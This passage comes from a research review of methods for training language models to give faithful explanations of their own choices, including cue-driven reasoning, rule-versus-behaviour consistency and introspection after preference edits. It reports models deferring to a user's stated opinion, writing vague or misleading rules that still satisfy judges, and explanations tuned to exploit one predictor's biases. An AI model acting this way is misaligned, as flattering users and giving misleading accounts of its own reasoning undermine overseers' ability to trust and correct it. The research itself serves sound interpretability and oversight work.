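The model answers both questions. A predictor reads the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the model's answer to the second. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, usually to state outright that the cue influenced the answer. It tries up to ten times, stopping once the predictor is right. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely, and the cycle repeats for up to six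 rounds.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answers no, but it answers yes when that remark is removed. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned the remark but justified answering no by calling the offence minor. After training, it argued for yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." A predictor can easily work out from this what the model would have answered without the remark.

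Hase and Potts scored the forecasts on cued questions with a measure that penalises both missed influences and false alarms:

score = √(share of cue-driven answers detected × share of other answers correctly cleared)

Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 35 points on general-knowledge questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor detected 12% of cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to cues absent from training. Describing the test in a Qwen model's prompt raised its score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

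The rewriting made training much more efficient. In a version without it, the model wrote eight attempts at each question, and training rewarded those that helped the predictor. That version took more than ten hours to reach a score that the version with rewriting reached in two. On new cues it levelled off at about 67%, compared with 81% with rewriting. It also lengthened the average reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

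But rewriting makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers know that a cue changed an answer because they ran the model without the cue, so the rewritten reasoning draws on evidence from outside the model. Training then teaches the model to produce similar reasoning before it answers, so a sentence about deferring to the user may become part of how the model reaches its answer. The reasoning would then be faithful, but partly because training had changed the process it describes.

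### General questions and cues against an answer

In a second version of the experiment, a language model wrote new questions related to the original ones, for example by swapping "most" for "least". Hase and Potts kept questions on which the model and the predictor disagreed about the right answer, so that the predictor would have to rely on the reasoning. On these questions, training improved the forecasts by only about two points.

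Only part of that improvement came from better reasoning. On the sentence problems, the advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4, and on one set of ethics questions it grew from 1.5 to 3. On another set of ethics questions and on legal questions, the forecasts improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, even for a predictor that didn't see the reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, the forecasts did not improve.

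A test of edited preferences is more like these general questions than like planted cues, because a new pair of flats may differ in any attribute, whereas a cue is a single feature that the model can learn to mention. Hase and Potts found a similar difficulty when they put the cue in the second question instead of the first. The model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. It guessed which of several cues to discuss, and its reasoning didn't help if it guessed wrong. Guessing should be less of a problem when every flat has the same five attributes, because one explanation can cover them all.

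Training also did little for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. The score rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, and from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. The model fitted its training examples perfectly but didn't generalise to new ones. Hase and Potts connect this to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly. This could matter for edited preferences, many of which include dislikes, though counting extra space as a drawback differs from reading that an answer is wrong.

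### Two ways to make explanations and choices agree

Training can make a model's explanations and choices match by changing either one. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried each approach separately on a small Llama model. The model wrote short rules about how it handles a type of request, and in separate conversations it responded to requests of that type. Eight copies of the same Llama model, each prompted with a different moral outlook, judged whether each response followed the rule. *Explanation training* changed the rules and kept the responses roughly fixed, while *behaviour training* did the reverse.

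One user asked the model to check university applicants' statements for cultural fit and to highlight minority candidates who might struggle with traditional values. The untrained model's rule excluded content that promotes discrimination, but the model offered to help, and none of the judges found the rule and the offer consistent. After behaviour training, it refused. After explanation training, it still offered to help, but its rule now excluded only extreme content, such as recipes for explosives. All eight judges approved both results.

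Pres and colleagues then gave the rules to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not used in the training, for two tests. In one, Gemini used the rules to predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. In the other, Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse according to the model's rule.

| Training | Normalised simulatability gain | Requests refused as the rule implied |
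|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanation | 0.81 | 92% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% |

Behaviour training made the model safer, cutting the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. It also raised the judges' scores, but the rules remained vague and misled Gemini more than before. The judges saw the response and checked whether it was compatible with the rule, and a rule can pass that test much more easily than it can support a correct prediction. In early attempts, the model often ended up giving "be safe" as its rule for everything, which is compatible with almost any response.

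The gain of 0.81 may also overstate how much the rules reveal. After explanation training, the rule for requests about the model's own authority excluded instructions for hacking credit-card systems and descriptions of suicide methods, both unrelated to the topic. A predictor can infer from such a rule that the model will comply with nearly everything else. Giving Gemini only the sentence "this model rarely refuses" would show how much of the gain comes from that inference.

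When a preference-edited model is trained to explain itself, it matters a great deal whether its description or its choices change. Suppose a model edited to prefer small flats still describes its old preference for large ones, and this description predicts 140 of its choices on 200 held-out pairs. After explanation training, its description predicts 180. The table shows two ways this could happen, using invented figures.

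| What agrees on the 200 pairs | Only the explanation changed | Only the choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Old explanation and old choices | 70% | 70% |
| New explanation and new choices | 90% | 90% |
| New explanation and old choices | 90% | 70% |
| Old explanation and new choices | 70% | 90% |
| Old choices and new choices | 100% | 80% |

The first two rows, the usual scores before and after training, don't differ between the two cases. The researcher can use the other rows to distinguish the cases, but only after recording the model's choices before explanation training and running the same pairs again afterwards. If the 60 original mismatches were the choices that the edit had changed, then in the second case the training has undone two thirds of the edit, and the model is drifting back to large flats even though its score has improved.

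Training a model to explain itself can unintentionally change its choices. Hase and Potts gave extra weight to reasoning that corrected the predictor's forecast, which is usually possible only when a cue has changed the answer. They warn that too much weight can make the model follow cues more often, and they chose a value that kept how often the larger models followed cues roughly constant. Penalising changes in ordinary behaviour is a more direct safeguard. Karvonen and colleagues found that such a penalty kept a model's behaviour almost fixed but didn't improve its predictions about itself.

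### Explanations tuned to one predictor

If one predictor supplies the reward, the model may learn to exploit that predictor's biases. For instance, if the predictor overestimates how often the model will change its answer, training might favour wording that merely sounds firm.

Testing explanations with a predictor that wasn't used in training is a partial check. The explanations in *Self-CTRL* passed this check, because training with Llama judges made them much more useful to Gemini. Hase and Potts got good results with predictors from both Qwen and DeepSeek, but their main experiment used the same predictor for training and testing. Their results show that the method works with different predictors, but don't show that reasoning trained for one helps the other.

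The new predictor should also be at least as capable as the one used in training. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, so they would have seemed successful if tested only with weak predictors. Several strong predictors may also share the same common-sense assumptions, and an explanation that relies on those assumptions could work for all of them except on changed items.

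When the explanation is a number, researchers can avoid the problem by scoring it directly against the model's behaviour. Pres and colleagues did this in an experiment that resembles a preference edit. They trained a Llama model to generate flips of 100 named coins, each with a randomly drawn chance of heads. For half the coins, the training examples never stated the chance of heads. They then rewarded the model for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips, with a penalty to keep the flips from changing.

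Accuracy here is R², which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports no better than giving the average for every coin. On the 40 coins used in this stage, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On ten other coins whose probabilities the model had never seen stated, it was 0.64, about the same as for a model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90. A developer could check an edited model similarly by asking for ratings as well as prose and comparing the ratings with the behavioural weights.

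### Explanations that follow current behaviour

Explanation training usually relies on records of how the model behaved at the start, which go out of date if the training also changes the model's behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a model trained on outdated records can still learn to describe its current behaviour rather than its former behaviour.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about what it would do if part of a prompt were missing. In the first task, the missing part was a hint for a multiple-choice question. In the second, it was an instruction given when asking the model to judge people's behaviour in Reddit posts. The third task asked whether the model would still refuse a request without a description of the user's role. The correct answers came from running the original model with and without that part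 of the prompt. A penalty during training kept the model's behaviour close to the original model's, though it still drifted somewhat.

The researchers then ran the trained model on new prompts and compared its explanations with its original behaviour and its current behaviour, which the training had never described. On the hint task, the explanations matched current behaviour about 88% of the time and original behaviour 78.5% of the time. Where the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current one in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for the Reddit posts and 63% for refusals.

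Guo and colleagues tested whether the first trained model described itself better because its behaviour had become simpler and easier for any model to describe. They trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the first trained model, and the copy was right only 78.5% of the time. The new behaviour was therefore no easier for another closely related model to learn, which makes the first model's better description of itself evidence of privileged access.

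The effect depended on the training conditions. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted much further, and its explanations fitted its original behaviour better than its new behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers updated the training answers at every step so that a set share agreed with the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70% agreed, and the explanations became much less accurate when 60% or fewer did. The model's behaviour matched the original only about half the time throughout this experiment, so agreement between the training answers and the model's current behaviour seems to matter more than closeness to the original model.

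However, 70% isn't a general threshold. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on answers that described a Llama model. These answers agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of examples, yet Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Faster training strengthened the effect even though it made the behaviour drift further. Training only a small adapter removed the effect, which matters in practice because developers often use adapters to edit models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain when the effect occurs.

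They also tested whether explanations and answers depended on the same internal activity. They took two prompts with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one but not the other. They copied the activity at one layer and one word from the first prompt into the second, measured how far this shifted the answer and the explanation, and repeated this for many layers and words.

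| Model | Correlation between shifts in answers and explanations |
|---|---|
| Trained with the behaviour penalty | 0.89 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.527 |
| Untrained | 0.20 |

Answers and explanations depended most clearly on the same activity in the model whose explanations followed its current behaviour, but the researchers tested this only on the hint task. For the answer the model would give without the hint, they found a clear correlation only when copying in one direction.

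### When further training changes the behaviour

Guo and colleagues also added training that changed the model's behaviour but included no explanations. In one experiment, they taught the model answers it could not have known beforehand, to invented questions such as how to classify a "sorvian crystal specimen". For 90.5% of these questions, the model then correctly described how removing a hint would affect its answer. On new invented questions, where its answers were essentially arbitrary, it was right 79.8% of the time. A model without the extra training described the changed model's behaviour only at chance level.

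The results were similar with more ordinary training data, including real chatbot conversations, warm replies that make a model more likely to agree with users, general web text and blunt refusals. Each dataset changed the model's behaviour, and the model's explanations then fitted the new behaviour better than the old. They also described the new behaviour better than explanations from a model without the extra training did.

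This is the most relevant result for edited models, because a preference edit also trains a model to make new choices without training it to explain them. If the model's explanations changed to match its new preferences in the same way, a developer wouldn't need to collect new explanations for every edit.

But the model was still being trained to explain itself, with the penalty on its behaviour for the original task, while the extra training on new data changed it. A preference edit made after the explanation training had ended could weaken the connection between the model's choices and its explanations. Binder and colleagues' experiment came closer to this order, and the model's predictions only partly followed the change in its behaviour.

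The tasks also differ from explaining preferences. Each question named the part of the prompt to remove, and the answer followed a fixed template, so the model could answer by simulating itself. To explain a choice between flats, it would have to report how much size and quiet matter. The experiments on agreeing with users and refusing requests did not test this.

Researchers could use Plunkett and colleagues' invented characters to test whether explanation training survives a preference edit. They could train a model to report the weights it uses for each character, then train it on choices alone to give the same characters new random weights. If the model still reported the old weights, the explanation training would not have survived the edit. If it reported the new ones, the researchers would need to compare it with a model that had the same edits but no training in reporting, because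 learning from choices can be enough to produce fairly accurate reports.
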